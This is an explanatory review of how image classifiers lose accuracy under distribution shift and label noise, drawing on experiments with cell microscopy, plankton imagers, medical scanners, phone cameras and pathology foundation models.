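# How image classifiers perform on data from other instruments and sources, and what label noise does to them

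## What changes when images come from another source?

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one class from a fixed list, such as a benign or a malignant mass, or one of seven parts of a cell. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which have many adjustable numbers (parameters) that a training procedure sets from examples. Developers divide a collection of images with recorded labels into three sets. They use the training set to set the parameters, the validation set to monitor progress, and the test set to measure how the finished classifier performs on images that played no part in training. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, warn that using the test set repeatedly during development leads to unrealistically good scores.

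For each image, the network computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which this prediction matches the recorded label. It does not account for the possibility that the recorded label may be wrong.

Developers usually make the test set by holding out a random part of the collection. The held-out images then share the instruments, operators, labelling habits and any other peculiarities of the training images, so high accuracy on them is evidence only about further images from the same collection. To show this, Lu, Schormann and colleagues (2019) built COOS-7, a set of 132,209 mouse-cell images described in *The Cells Out of Sample (COOS) dataset and benchmarks*. A convolutional network of that time had an error rate, averaged over the classes, of 1.2% on randomly held-out cells and 5.4% on cells imaged on another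 day with another microscope.

A classifier is trained on source data and then used on target data, which come from another instrument or collection. A distribution shift is any difference between the two datasets in their images, their labels, or how the images relate to the labels.

### From the object to the recorded label

COOS-7 is a convenient case for following one object all the way to its label, because Lu and colleagues documented each step.

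Mouse cells vary in shape and size, and temperature and humidity influence that variation, so cells imaged on one day tend to resemble each other more than cells imaged in different seasons. Images from other sources may differ more, because they show another species or come from an older group of patients.

Differences in how samples are prepared can also change the images. The laboratory grew the cells on plates with 384 wells. The cells in each well carry one of seven fluorescent proteins, each of which lights up a different part of the cell, and a dye marks the nucleus. Wells at the edge of a plate are more exposed to the environment than wells in the middle. In pathology, staining procedures differ between medical centres (Matta, Lamard and colleagues, 2024, *A Systematic Review of Generalization Research in Medical Image Classification*).

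Different instruments can produce slightly different illumination and contrast. The two sites that contributed images to COOS-7 used the same model of microscope with the same type of objective, so switching between their microscopes is only a small change of instrument. With ordinary cameras, the lens, exposure, aperture and sensor sensitivity all vary.

Software then turns the picture into the image that the classifier receives, and this processing can differ even between laboratories with identical microscopes. In COOS-7, a segmentation program located the nuclei and cut out a 64-by-64-pixel square around each cell, and the researchers rescaled the raw intensities before training. For photographs, *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) lists JPEG compression, sharpening, the amount of resizing and the interpolation method.

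People also choose which images enter a dataset. The COOS-7 team inspected candidate wells by eye and kept only those that had no defects or contamination and whose images looked consistent with their label. A laboratory that runs the classifier on every well does not exclude any wells this way.

A new instrument can change the labels as well as the images when people assign labels by looking at the images. Most photograph collections are labelled this way, and a blurred picture of the same object may get another name. In COOS-7, by contrast, the protein in the well determines the label. Castro and colleagues suggest testing which kind a label is by asking whether it would have been different if somebody had digitally edited the image beforehand. A biopsy result would not change, but a dermatologist's reading of a skin photograph as "suspicious" could.

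### Kinds of shift

Write x for an image and y for its label. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of image and label in a source, and it splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x)

Here p(x) describes which images occur, and p(y | x) describes which label goes with a given image.

Under covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. A second microscope with a brighter lamp produces lighter images of the same cells, but the correct label for a Golgi apparatus (one of the seven cell parts) is still "Golgi". The change is called an instrument shift when the device or its settings cause it and the objects are the same.

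Class frequencies can change too. If we split the joint distribution the other way, as p(x, y) = p(y) p(x | y), then p(y) changes and p(x | y), the appearance of each class, does not. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) calls this label shift, and others call it prevalence shift. Suppose a classifier recognises 98% of Golgi cells and 70% of early endosomes (small sorting compartments in the cell). Its accuracy is 84% on plates with equal numbers of both, but 72.8% on plates with nine endosomes for each Golgi, even though its accuracy on each class is unchanged.

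Class frequencies can differ extremely between sources. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports 27 malignant cases out of 103 at Emory University, 36 out of 78 in the test data from Duke, and 447 out of 449 in a third collection, iCAD. Calling every mass malignant would give an accuracy of 26%, 46% and 99.6% respectively. The best guess for an ambiguous image also depends on the class frequencies. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class y given the image in the target data is proportional to the same probability in the source data multiplied by p_target(y) / p_source(y). *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) explains that picking the class with the highest score is therefore highly sensitive to prevalence.

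Annotation shift is a change in p(y | x) caused by differences in how people label images. For example, two laboratories that sort cells by eye might label a cell with a diffuse glow and a few bright dots differently, one as "cytosol" and the other as "early endosome". A classifier trained on the first laboratory's data would then score lower on the second's, even though its ability to recognize visual patterns had not changed. Differing severity scales for diabetic eye disease are a documented medical case. Correcting the shift may require the laboratories to relabel part of the data, according to *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019), the preprint of the article by Castro and colleagues.

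The terminology is not settled. Matta and colleagues classify scanner differences as covariate shift, whereas *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* classifies them as "conditional shift", a change in p(x | y). Both descriptions can be true of one scanner. A classifier depends on p(y | x) staying the same, and with a poorer instrument it may not. If coarse optics make Golgi and peroxisomes look alike, an image that once indicated a single class now fits two.

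Several shifts also tend to occur together, and it is hard to tell from a classifier's outputs which one has occurred. A change in image characteristics can alter the distribution of outputs in much the same way as a change in disease frequency, a problem that *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) addresses. The two changes need different corrections. Recalibrating the outputs can correct for changed disease frequencies, but only if nothing else has shifted, and corrections for a new scanner fail when disease frequencies have also changed.

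### Wrong labels and disputed labels

A dataset has label noise when some of its recorded labels are wrong. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) models this noise as a corrupting function c that takes the true label y and returns the recorded one. In the simplest version, an annotator presses the wrong key with a small probability ε, and every other class is equally likely. Because these mistakes are random, the correct label remains the most frequent one for any kind of image as long as they are few, and a classifier can still learn it from a large training set.

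People rarely err so evenly. They confuse classes that look alike, and they do so more often when the image is faint or cropped. In tests by Lu and colleagues, classifiers most often mistook early endosomes for the endoplasmic reticulum or the Golgi, and the Golgi for peroxisomes or the inner mitochondrial membrane. These were not labeling errors, since the COOS-7 labels come from the wells, but a person sorting the cells by eye would probably confuse the same pairs. A corrupting function c that depends only on the true class can represent confusion between two classes, but c would also have to depend on x to represent mistakes that cluster on blurred images. Concentrated mistakes are also harder to offset with more data. If annotators label every faint Golgi a peroxisome, a classifier trained on those labels learns to do the same.

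Many images have more than one correct label. *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) gives the examples of "grass" and "lawn", and of "painting" and "picture", where labellers may choose different words for the same thing. A photograph of a desk may also show a laptop, a cup and a lamp. Labellers who choose differently in these cases haven't made a mistake, but if the dataset allows only one label per image, a prediction that matches another valid label counts as wrong. Multi-label accuracy partly solves this by counting a prediction as right if it matches any valid label.

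The effect of wrong labels also depends on whether they are in the training set or the test set. Wrong training labels can change the classifier, while wrong test labels change only its score. If a share ε of the test labels is wrong, a classifier that is right about every image scores 1 − ε. The two effects interact when the training and test labels contain the same systematic error. For example, a network that has learned to label faint Golgi as peroxisomes is scored as correct on a held-out split, but as wrong on data from a laboratory with better labels. The measured drop then reflects an error the network was already making on the original data.

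### How recognisable a source is

Torralba and Efros measured how much image datasets differ with a test they called "Name That Dataset". They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 well-known datasets to predict which dataset an image came from. It was right for 39% of new images, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training data. Subject matter explains part of this, because some datasets had more city scenes and others more single objects. They therefore repeated the test using only cut-out cars from five datasets, and accuracy was 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. Side views were more common in Caltech-101, and racing cars in ImageNet.

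Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test of naming an image's source, using much larger collections whose makers had aimed for variety: YFCC (photographs from Flickr), CC (captioned images from the internet) and DataComp (captioned images from a general crawl of the web). A modern convolutional network, trained on a million images from each, named the source of 84.7% of held-out images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training images as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. As a control, Liu and He drew three sham datasets at random from YFCC alone. The network could memorise small training sets of this kind perfectly, but it was right on only about a third of new images, as expected when the datasets don't differ.

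What the network picks up is in dispute. Liu and He argued that low-level traces could not be the main explanation, because accuracy was still 78.4% after they had reduced every image to 64 by 64 pixels. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, stripped the images down in other ways and trained a new classifier each time:

| What remained of the image | Accuracy in naming the dataset |
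|---|---|
| Full image | 82.0% |
| Map of object types | 69.8% |
| Machine-written long caption | 66.1% |
| Machine-written short caption | 63.8% |
| Average colour | 48.5% |

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, reject the view that networks tell the three collections apart mainly by image content. The collections differ in the original size of their images, and resizing the images to a common size leaves traces of the original size. They fed meaningless computer-generated textures to networks trained on the real datasets. Of 1,000 textures made at 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, one network assigned 808 to DataComp. At 640 by 640 pixels, it assigned only 226 to DataComp and 510 to CC. When they grouped real images by visual content, without using the dataset names, the groups matched the datasets for just 46.95% of images.

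That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because grouping follows the largest differences among images, and those may not be the differences that separate the collections. A simple classifier trained on the same image features reached 66.91%. Zeng and colleagues got about 65% from captions alone, and a caption can hardly reveal how an image was resized. Most likely, the collections differ in both content and processing, and a network uses both.

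Ramos and colleagues separated the effect of the camera from that of the content by photographing 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. They then tested how well 47 pretrained networks could match each photograph to its counterpart. The networks did worse when the competing images came from the same type of camera as the query, and one fell from almost perfect to below 85%. The content of each pair was the same, so the camera itself had affected the image features.

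None of these experiments measures how much accuracy a classifier loses at a new source. A recognisable mark does harm when it correlates with the class. Wiles and colleagues give the hospital where a mammogram was taken as an example of a nuisance feature, a property that has no bearing on the correct label but that a model may use. If one hospital supplied most of the cancers in the training data, recognising its scanner helps to predict cancer. A random held-out split contains the same correlation, so using the cue also improves the test score, but the cue is useless at a hospital outside the training data.

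## How much accuracy is lost when the instrument changes?

To isolate the effect of the instrument, researchers would have to image the same objects with two devices, label the objects directly rather than from the images, and compare a classifier's accuracy on the two sets of images. Few experiments meet all these conditions. A pathology slide can go through several scanners, but doctors rarely scan a patient twice just to compare devices, and living cells change between imaging sessions. In most published comparisons, therefore, something else changes along with the device.

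A classifier trained on one device may score lower on a second only because the second device's images are blurrier and would be harder for any classifier. A classifier trained on the second device's own images is a better baseline, because it shows how well those images can be classified at all. The gap between the two classifiers' scores on those images is a fairer estimate of the loss.

### Another day and another microscope

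Lu and colleagues gave COOS-7 four test sets that differ increasingly from the 41,456 training images. The first contains random held-out images from the training plates. The second comes from different wells on the same plates, all at the plate's edge. The third comes from the two most recent plates of each class, which the team usually grew and imaged months after the training plates. The fourth comes from one plate per class at a collaborating institution, which grew the cells itself and imaged them with its own microscope on a different day.

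The table gives the errors in percent, averaged over the seven classes, for DeepLoc (an 11-layer convolutional network designed for yeast cell images) and three simpler classifiers built on ready-made image features.

| Classifier | Held-out images | Other wells | Later day | Other day and microscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLoc | 1.2 | 1.5 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Self-supervised features, logistic regression | 1.5 | 1.9 | 8.7 | 6.0 |
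| Features from a network trained on photographs, logistic regression | 4.2 | 4.1 | 8.2 | 6.7 |
| Texture statistics, nearest neighbours | 11.8 | 11.2 | 17.6 | 25.6 |

DeepLoc lost more accuracy on images taken on a later day with the same microscope than on images from another microscope at another institution, even though the second set was also taken on a different day. The same is true of all 22 classifiers in the benchmark that use neural-network features. The three that use texture statistics did worse on the other microscope, perhaps because such statistics respond directly to contrast and grain.

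The experiment cannot separate the effect of the second microscope from that of the day or the site, so it does not show that the microscope helped. The collaborating institution also contributed only four plates, so the 30,772 cells in that set are far from independent, and a peculiarity of one plate affects thousands of them at once. The experiment does show that day-to-day variation alone can lower accuracy by six points. Researchers who image with a second device on a later date may therefore attribute to the device a loss caused by the change of date.

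The loss on the other microscope also came almost entirely from one class. DeepLoc's sensitivity for early endosomes (the share of them that it recognised) fell from 0.989 on held-out images to 0.684 on the other microscope, where it missed nearly a third of them. Its sensitivity stayed above 0.97 for each of the other six classes, and their average error was 1.2% on held-out images and 1.1% on the other microscope.

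### The same plankton cultures in three instruments

The two microscopes in COOS-7 were the same model. In *DAPlankton*, Batrakhanov, Eerola and colleagues (2024) compared instruments of different makes. They ran cultures of 15 phytoplankton species through a CytoSense, a FlowCam and an Imaging FlowCytobot (IFCB), which photograph single plankton particles as water carries them past a camera, producing 47,471 images. Each culture contained one species, so the culture determined the label. A person checked the images only to remove poor ones and strays from other cultures.

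This design rules out annotation shift almost completely and keeps the species the same, but the individual cells still differ, and so does the way the instruments select them. The CytoSense and the IFCB took a picture when they detected chlorophyll fluorescence, whereas the FlowCam used a different trigger mode. The FlowCam also has a colour camera. These differences are part of how the instruments are normally used, but they mean that the measured loss reflects some difference in which particles were photographed, as well as a change in how they look.

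Batrakhanov and colleagues trained two older network designs, AlexNet and ResNet-18, on images from one instrument and tested them on images from another. Guessing would be right for about 7% of images.

| Training instrument → test instrument | AlexNet | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 with Deep MEDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFCB → CytoSense | 64.5% | 40.1% | 81.1% |
| CytoSense → IFCB | 51.6% | 48.5% | 87.6% |
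| FlowCam → IFCB | 38.5% | 39.3% | 73.8% |
| IFCB → FlowCam | 31.7% | 13.8% | 55.5% |
| FlowCam → CytoSense | 25.9% | 25.4% | 60.9% |
| CytoSense → FlowCam | 19.0% | 6.3% | 43.1% |
| Average | 38.5% | 28.9% | 67.0% |

The last column shows the effect of domain adaptation, which trains a network on labelled source images and unlabelled images from the target instrument. The method used, Deep MEDA, maps the features from both instruments into a shared space and reduces the divergence between them. It raised ResNet-18's average by 38 points.

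Two other methods helped less. Deep CORAL, which makes the covariances of the features match across instruments, brought AlexNet's average to 48.2%. CDAN trains a second network to tell which instrument an image came from, while the classifier learns features that make this difficult. With AlexNet, CDAN worked well between the IFCB and the CytoSense (84.7% and 86.9%), but it slightly lowered accuracy on FlowCam images when the network was trained on images from either of the other two instruments. Batrakhanov and colleagues suspect that CDAN aligns the two sets of images as a whole without regard to class, so that when the instruments differ a lot and the species look alike, it can match images of one species to images of another.

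The benchmark does not include the accuracy of a network trained and tested on the same instrument, so the loss cannot be calculated directly, but the adapted networks give a lower limit on it. After adaptation with Deep MEDA, the AlexNet trained on CytoSense images classified 87.7% of IFCB images correctly. At least that accuracy must therefore be possible on IFCB images, which means that without adaptation, changing instruments lowered accuracy by at least 36 points. The same reasoning gives a loss of at least 28 points from the CytoSense to the FlowCam.

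The results for natural samples are less clear-cut. In a second set of 64,453 images from the Baltic Sea, experts sorted the particles by eye into 31 classes. Class frequencies differ greatly between the instruments: one group of cyanobacteria has 109 images from the CytoSense and 12,280 from the IFCB. AlexNet without adaptation reached 51.1% accuracy when trained on IFCB images and tested on CytoSense images, and 61.7% in the other direction. CDAN raised these to 76.3% and 64.8%, while Deep MEDA, the best method for the cultures, left the first almost unchanged and lowered the second to 57.3%. Any of these figures may reflect the instruments, the class frequencies or the sorting. Plankton researchers mostly face several such differences at once. According to *Self-Supervised Pretraining for Fine-Grained Plankton Recognition* (2025), existing plankton datasets vary in both instrument and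 species, and a model trained on one often fails on another.

### Medical scanners from different manufacturers

In *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in seven public medical datasets. They split each dataset in two by scanner manufacturer, trained a network on each part, and tested both networks on held-out patients from both parts. They repeated this ten times with different random seeds. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

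When a network was applied to images from the other manufacturer's machines, its AUC fell on average by 0.097 for magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), 0.067 for X-ray and 0.02 for computed tomography (CT). In a few cases it rose slightly.

These averages compare a network's score on one group of patients with its score on another, so they include any difference in how difficult the patients are. The AUCs that Guo and colleagues report also allow the fairer comparison, between two networks on the same test patients. Six of the datasets have all the necessary values:

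| Task | Test scanner | Trained on the same make | Trained on the other make | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate MRI, tumour | Siemens | 0.791 | 0.657 | −0.134 |
| Prostate MRI, tumour | Others | 0.692 | 0.505 | −0.187 |
| Breast MRI, tumour stage | GE | 0.836 | 0.796 | −0.040 |
| Breast MRI, tumour stage | Siemens | 0.791 | 0.764 | −0.027 |
| Chest X-ray, enlarged heart | Maker "3" | 0.898 | 0.801 | −0.097 |
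| Chest X-ray, enlarged heart | Maker "5" | 0.917 | 0.880 | −0.037 |
| Lung CT, malignancy | GE | 0.932 | 0.895 | −0.037 |
| Lung CT, malignancy | Others | 0.943 | 0.900 | −0.043 |
| Head and neck CT, tumour | GE | 0.942 | 0.928 | −0.014 |
| Head and neck CT, tumour | Others | 0.943 | 0.924 | −0.019 |
| Throat CT, papillomavirus | GE | 0.749 | 0.738 | −0.011 |
| Throat CT, papillomavirus | Toshiba | 0.725 | 0.751 | +0.026 |

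MRI ranks first because of the prostate data; the breast MRI networks lost about as much as the lung CT networks. The prostate scans come from three Dutch centres, and if the centres bought from different manufacturers, splitting the data by manufacturer also splits the patients by hospital. This confounding is less of a worry for the breast scans, which all come from Duke University, so their loss of three or four hundredths is probably closer to the effect of the scanner alone. The X-ray average comes from a single dataset.

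Across the ten runs, the AUCs for breast MRI had standard deviations of 0.085 to 0.138, much larger than the differences between the networks. Guo and colleagues also did not equalise the amount of training data between manufacturers, and a network trained on fewer patients would do worse on any scanner. The study is good evidence that a change of manufacturer usually reduces accuracy, but weaker evidence for its ranking of the three techniques.

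### Five phones in front of one screen

Photographing a screen comes closer to changing only the instrument, because a screen can show every camera exactly the same picture. Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, mounted five phones in front of a computer screen in a darkened room and showed them 1,537 pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks. They gave the photographs to one fixed network, MobileNetV2, and judged its answers by hand, accepting more than one label where ImageNet's classes overlap.

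The network's accuracy was between 59% and 64% on every phone, but it classified 14 to 17% of the pictures correctly on at least one phone and incorrectly on at least one other. Errors on different phones largely offset each other, so comparing average accuracy misses most of the effect of changing phones. The network's labels differed much more often between phones than between repeated photographs from one phone, where some disagreement is unavoidable. For example, it labelled two photographs that a motionless Samsung phone took a second apart "bubble" and "water bottle".

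To find the cause, Cidon and colleagues took unprocessed images from two of the phones and varied one step at a time. Converting the same raw data with two programs, as a stand-in for the phones' own image processors, produced conflicting answers for 14.1% of images. Saving in different file formats produced conflicts for 9.7%, and saving as JPEG at three quality levels for 7.6%, although accuracy at the three levels stayed between 54.0% and 54.5%. They found no evidence that the phones' processors or operating systems contributed much. Much of the apparent difference between cameras may therefore come from software that runs after the sensor captures the image. Fine-tuning the network to tolerate such variation reduced the conflicts by up to about 75%.

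MobileNetV2 was trained on ImageNet photographs, so none of the phones was the source instrument. The experiment therefore measures how much the phones differ from each other, but not how much accuracy the network lost in going from ImageNet photographs to phone photographs.

### One camera with different settings

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, varied the settings of a single camera. Their dataset, ImageNet-ES, starts from 2,000 photographs in Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class part of ImageNet. The team showed each photograph on a large screen in a dark room, with two ceiling lamps on or off, and photographed it again. In the test half they took five shots with automatic exposure and 27 with manual settings, using every combination of three values each of:

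- ISO, the sensor's sensitivity to light, where high values brighten the image but add noise;
- shutter speed, the time for which the sensor collects light;
- aperture, the width of the lens opening.

The labels and objects are the same as in the original photographs, so any change in accuracy comes from a mixture of sensor settings, room light and showing the photographs on a screen. The screen seems to have little effect. OpenCLIP-h, a large vision-language model (one that learned from images paired with text), classified 94.7% of the original photographs correctly, and also 94.7% of the photographs taken at its best manual setting. With automatic exposure it fell to 79.1%. A standard ResNet-50 network fell from 86.3% to 80.1% at its best setting, and to 32.2% with automatic exposure. Most of the models did worse with automatic exposure than their average across all 27 manual settings,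 even though some of those settings are extreme. Camera makers tune automatic exposure for human eyes, and the best settings for the classifiers often produced pictures that people found too light.

Digital distortions were a poor substitute for real degraded images in training. When Baek and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with strong digital distortions, its accuracy rose from 51.7% to 57.4% on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of such distortions, but fell from 50.4% to 49.1% on ImageNet-ES, a benchmark of re-photographed images. Fine-tuning on some re-photographed images instead raised ImageNet-ES accuracy to 55.8%.

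A screen emits its own light, so the lamps have less effect on a photograph of it. For ImageNet-ES-Diverse, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025, *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*) therefore printed 1,000 of the pictures and photographed the prints under six lighting conditions, again with automatic exposure and 27 manual settings. They also proposed a remedy called Lens, which leaves the classifier unchanged. It photographs a scene at several settings, runs the classifier on each photograph, and keeps the one on which the classifier is most confident.

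| Model | Original pictures | Screen, automatic | Screen, Lens | Prints, automatic | Prints, Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0% | 32.1% | 78.6% | 17.6% | 43.3% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 88.1% | 62.0% | 83.5% | 33.6% | 55.7% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.9% | 79.0% | 93.0% | 45.5% | 74.4% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 93.1% | 62.8% | 82.9% |
| Average of 12 models | 90.7% | 59.8% | 85.6% | 34.2% | 59.8% |

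The large pretrained models lost less accuracy than the others, but on the prints OpenCLIP-h still lost about 49 points and DINOv2-g, a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained only on images, lost about 32.

Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, found that much of the accuracy loss in these figures may come from the printing rather than from poor camera settings. They reprinted 20 of the source pictures and photographed them with a different camera under one studio lamp at five intensities. They used the same grid of manual settings and the same 12 models.

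| Version of the 20 pictures | Automatic exposure | Lens | Best setting for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released ImageNet-ES-Diverse images | 28.4% | 49.0% | 74.6% |
| Small print | 53.9% | 52.3% | 79.2% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9% | 59.5% | 81.3% |
| Large print | 86.3% | 85.1% | 94.7% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6% | 87.0% | 95.8% |

With the same camera, lamp and settings, printing the pictures larger raised accuracy under automatic exposure by 32 points. Lens beat automatic exposure by more than 20 points on the released images, but this advantage disappeared in all four versions. The released automatic exposures look darker and blurrier than the new ones. Yuan and colleagues used only 20 pictures and could not match the original lighting, so they have not shown which step went wrong in the original. Their results do show that the size of the loss in ImageNet-ES-Diverse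 depends heavily on how its makers reproduced and framed the pictures. In a trial with four real objects under three kinds of lighting, Lens again had no consistent advantage, but with only 12 combinations, one changed answer moves a model's score by eight points.

The last column of the table also needs some caution, because it counts a picture as correct if the classifier gets it right at any of the 27 settings, and choosing that setting requires knowing the correct label. Some of these successes are lucky guesses that no real camera control could reproduce. On ImageNet-ES, the same calculation gives an average of 95.4%, higher than the 90.7% for the original photographs.

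### Adapting the exposure instead of the model

Even so, a camera that takes several exposures gives a classifier information that later processing cannot restore, such as detail in an area that one exposure left completely white. *Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CLIP, a 2021 vision-language model that classifies an image by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP recognised 87.6% of the original pictures, but only 49.0% of the ImageNet-ES images and 37.7% of the ImageNet-ES-Diverse images taken with automatic exposure. Seven methods that adapt the model or its predictions to each image after capture reached at most 58.2% on ImageNet-ES and 41.7% on ImageNet-ES-Diverse.

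Their own method, MVP, leaves the model's parameters alone and works on the exposures:

1. The camera photographs the scene at all 27 settings, and the program makes 63 cropped or mirrored copies of each photograph.
2. For each setting i, the program computes the mean μ and the variance σ² of the image features in each of the model's first L layers (L = 3), using only the more confident copies. It compares them with the same statistics for ordinary ImageNet pictures, marked s:

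   S_i = −(1/L) Σ_l ( ‖μ_i,l − μ_s,l‖² + ‖σ²_i,l − σ²_s,l‖² )

3. It keeps the five settings with the highest S, whose features are most like those of ordinary pictures.
4. Of the 320 copies from these settings, it keeps the 3% with the least uncertain predictions, and the class that most of them predict wins.

MVP reached 87.9% on ImageNet-ES and 67.3% on ImageNet-ES-Diverse. Part of that gain comes from the model it starts with, MaPLe, a version of CLIP with additional trained inputs. MaPLe with Lens, which takes just as many photographs but simply chooses by confidence, reached 84.4% and 64.7%, so MVP's more elaborate procedure added about three points. Choosing by confidence is risky because a classifier can assign high confidence to a wrong answer on a bad exposure. Many of Lens's wrong choices had features far from those of ordinary pictures, which is the reason for step 2.

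Capturing all 27 photographs takes 2.4 seconds, so the method suits a fixed surveillance camera better than a moving car. With six settings, MVP still reached 86.7% and 63.8%. Im and colleagues did not test their method on prints like those of Yuan and colleagues, where automatic exposure already worked well, so we don't know how much sensor-level adaptation would improve accuracy on such prints.

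### What sets the size of the loss

Across these experiments, the loss ranges from almost nothing to most of a classifier's accuracy. Guo and colleagues attribute the differences among medical techniques to how standardised their settings are. An MRI operator can choose the echo time, repetition time and flip angle, each of which changes the contrast between tissues. In the breast MRI dataset, GE and Siemens scans differ in the distribution of all three. X-ray images depend on the energy, dose and angle of the beam. CT also has variable settings, such as slice thickness and dose, but manufacturers and hospitals standardise them much more. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it. It did not relate the loss to the settings of individual scans, and manufacturers keep their own image processing secret. The plankton and microscope results fit the explanation, since accuracy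 fell by a few points between two microscopes of the same model and by dozens of points across three unrelated flow instruments, although the classes and networks also differed.

How similar the classes look matters at least as much. In COOS-7, the cytosol and the nuclear envelope resemble no other class, and Lu and colleagues found that classifiers recognised them well in every test set. Early endosomes do resemble other classes, and a small change in the image was enough to cause errors. DeepLoc mostly mistook them for the endoplasmic reticulum on the later day and for the Golgi on the other microscope. The errors also depended on the features. With self-supervised features, a logistic regression recognised only 75% of Golgi cells on the later day but 98% on the other microscope, whereas with features from a network trained on photographs it recognised 85% and 87%. Testing on one new instrument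 can therefore miss a weakness that would appear on another. Lu and colleagues had chosen distinct classes, so accuracy might fall further in a routine screen with more similar classes.

Finally, accuracy falls less when the new instrument's settings overlap with those used for the training images. The IFCB and the CytoSense produce similar images, and networks transferred between them far more successfully than to or from the FlowCam. The camera experiments are a more direct test, because MVP's score S measures how close an exposure is to ordinary pictures. When Im and colleagues replaced the five closest settings with five random ones and changed nothing else, accuracy on the prints fell from 67.3% to 61.9%. On the screen pictures it fell only from 87.9% to 86.5%, presumably because more of the settings there gave usable images.

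Overlap across the whole dataset isn't enough if there is too little within each class, as when one hospital's scanner supplies most of the cancer images. Ramos and colleagues processed training images from the test image's class one way, such as with a particular level of JPEG compression, and images from all other classes another way. This could raise or lower a nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy, depending on which group was processed in the same way as the test image.

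## Do large pretrained models remove the dependence on the instrument?

If accuracy falls less when a new instrument's images resemble the training images, then a large enough training set from enough sources might already contain images like those from most new instruments. Foundation models are a test of this idea because they are pretrained on broad data. They are large networks whose image features developers reuse for many tasks. In the camera experiments, such models still lost dozens of points on photographs of prints.

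Digital pathology allows a cleaner test, because a stained piece of tissue on a glass slide stays the same while a laboratory scans it on several devices. Before foundation models, accuracy depended heavily on the scanner. Aubreville (2021), in *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, tested networks that find dividing cells in breast tumours. They reached an average F1 score of 0.683 when their training images came from the same scanner as the test images, and 0.325 when the training images came from one other scanner. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of dividing cells found with the share of detections that are correct.)

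### From a glass slide to a prediction

A laboratory cuts a thin section of tissue and stains it, usually with haematoxylin and eosin, which colour cell nuclei blue-purple and most other material pink. A scanner then produces a whole-slide image, which is too large for a network to process at once, so software cuts it into tiles of, for example, 256 by 256 pixels.

A pathology foundation model turns each tile into a feature vector z, a list of 512 to 2,560 numbers depending on the model. Developers train it without diagnostic labels. In DINOv2, the most common method, the network learns to give similar vectors to differently cropped and recoloured versions of a tile, and to fill in the features of hidden patches. The training collections are very large. *HERO* (Kong, Radovich and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent model from Caris Life Sciences trained on 500 million tiles from about 575,000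 slides.

Researchers then usually freeze the model, meaning that they leave its parameters unchanged, and train a small classifier on the vectors. The simplest is a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in z by a weight, adds the results to a constant b, and converts the sum s into a probability p:

s = w · z + b,  p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

To classify a whole slide, another small network first combines the vectors of all the slide's tiles into one vector, giving more weight to the tiles that matter most for the task.

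Pretraining does not separate features of the tissue from effects of laboratory technique. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) points out that pretraining rewards vectors that capture any recurring structure in the images, which includes a particular laboratory's colours as well as cell shapes. The small classifier can then use those colours as a nuisance feature.

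### The robustness index

*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tests which kind of structure dominates by finding the 50 tiles with the most similar vectors to each of 2,000 tiles from five cancer types and five medical centres. Its robustness index is the number of these neighbours with the same cancer type divided by the number from the same centre, both summed over all tiles.

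Suppose a breast cancer tile from centre A has these ten nearest neighbours:

| Type of neighbour | Number |
|---|---|
| Breast cancer, centre A | 6 |
| Breast cancer, another centre | 1 |
| Another cancer, centre A | 2 |
| Another cancer, another centre | 1 |

Seven neighbours share the cancer type and eight share the centre, so the index is 7/8, or 0.875. The six neighbours that share both count in the numerator and the denominator, which pulls the index towards 1, although we cannot tell from them whether cancer type or centre made them close.

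Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, introduced a benchmark called PathoROB with a revised index that leaves these neighbours out. Let SO be the number of neighbours with the same biology from another centre, and OS the number with other biology from the same centre:

RI = SO / (SO + OS)

In the example this gives 1/3. The revised index ranges from 0 to 1. For any given set of neighbours, it exceeds 0.5 exactly when the original ratio exceeds 1, because both mean that SO is larger than OS.

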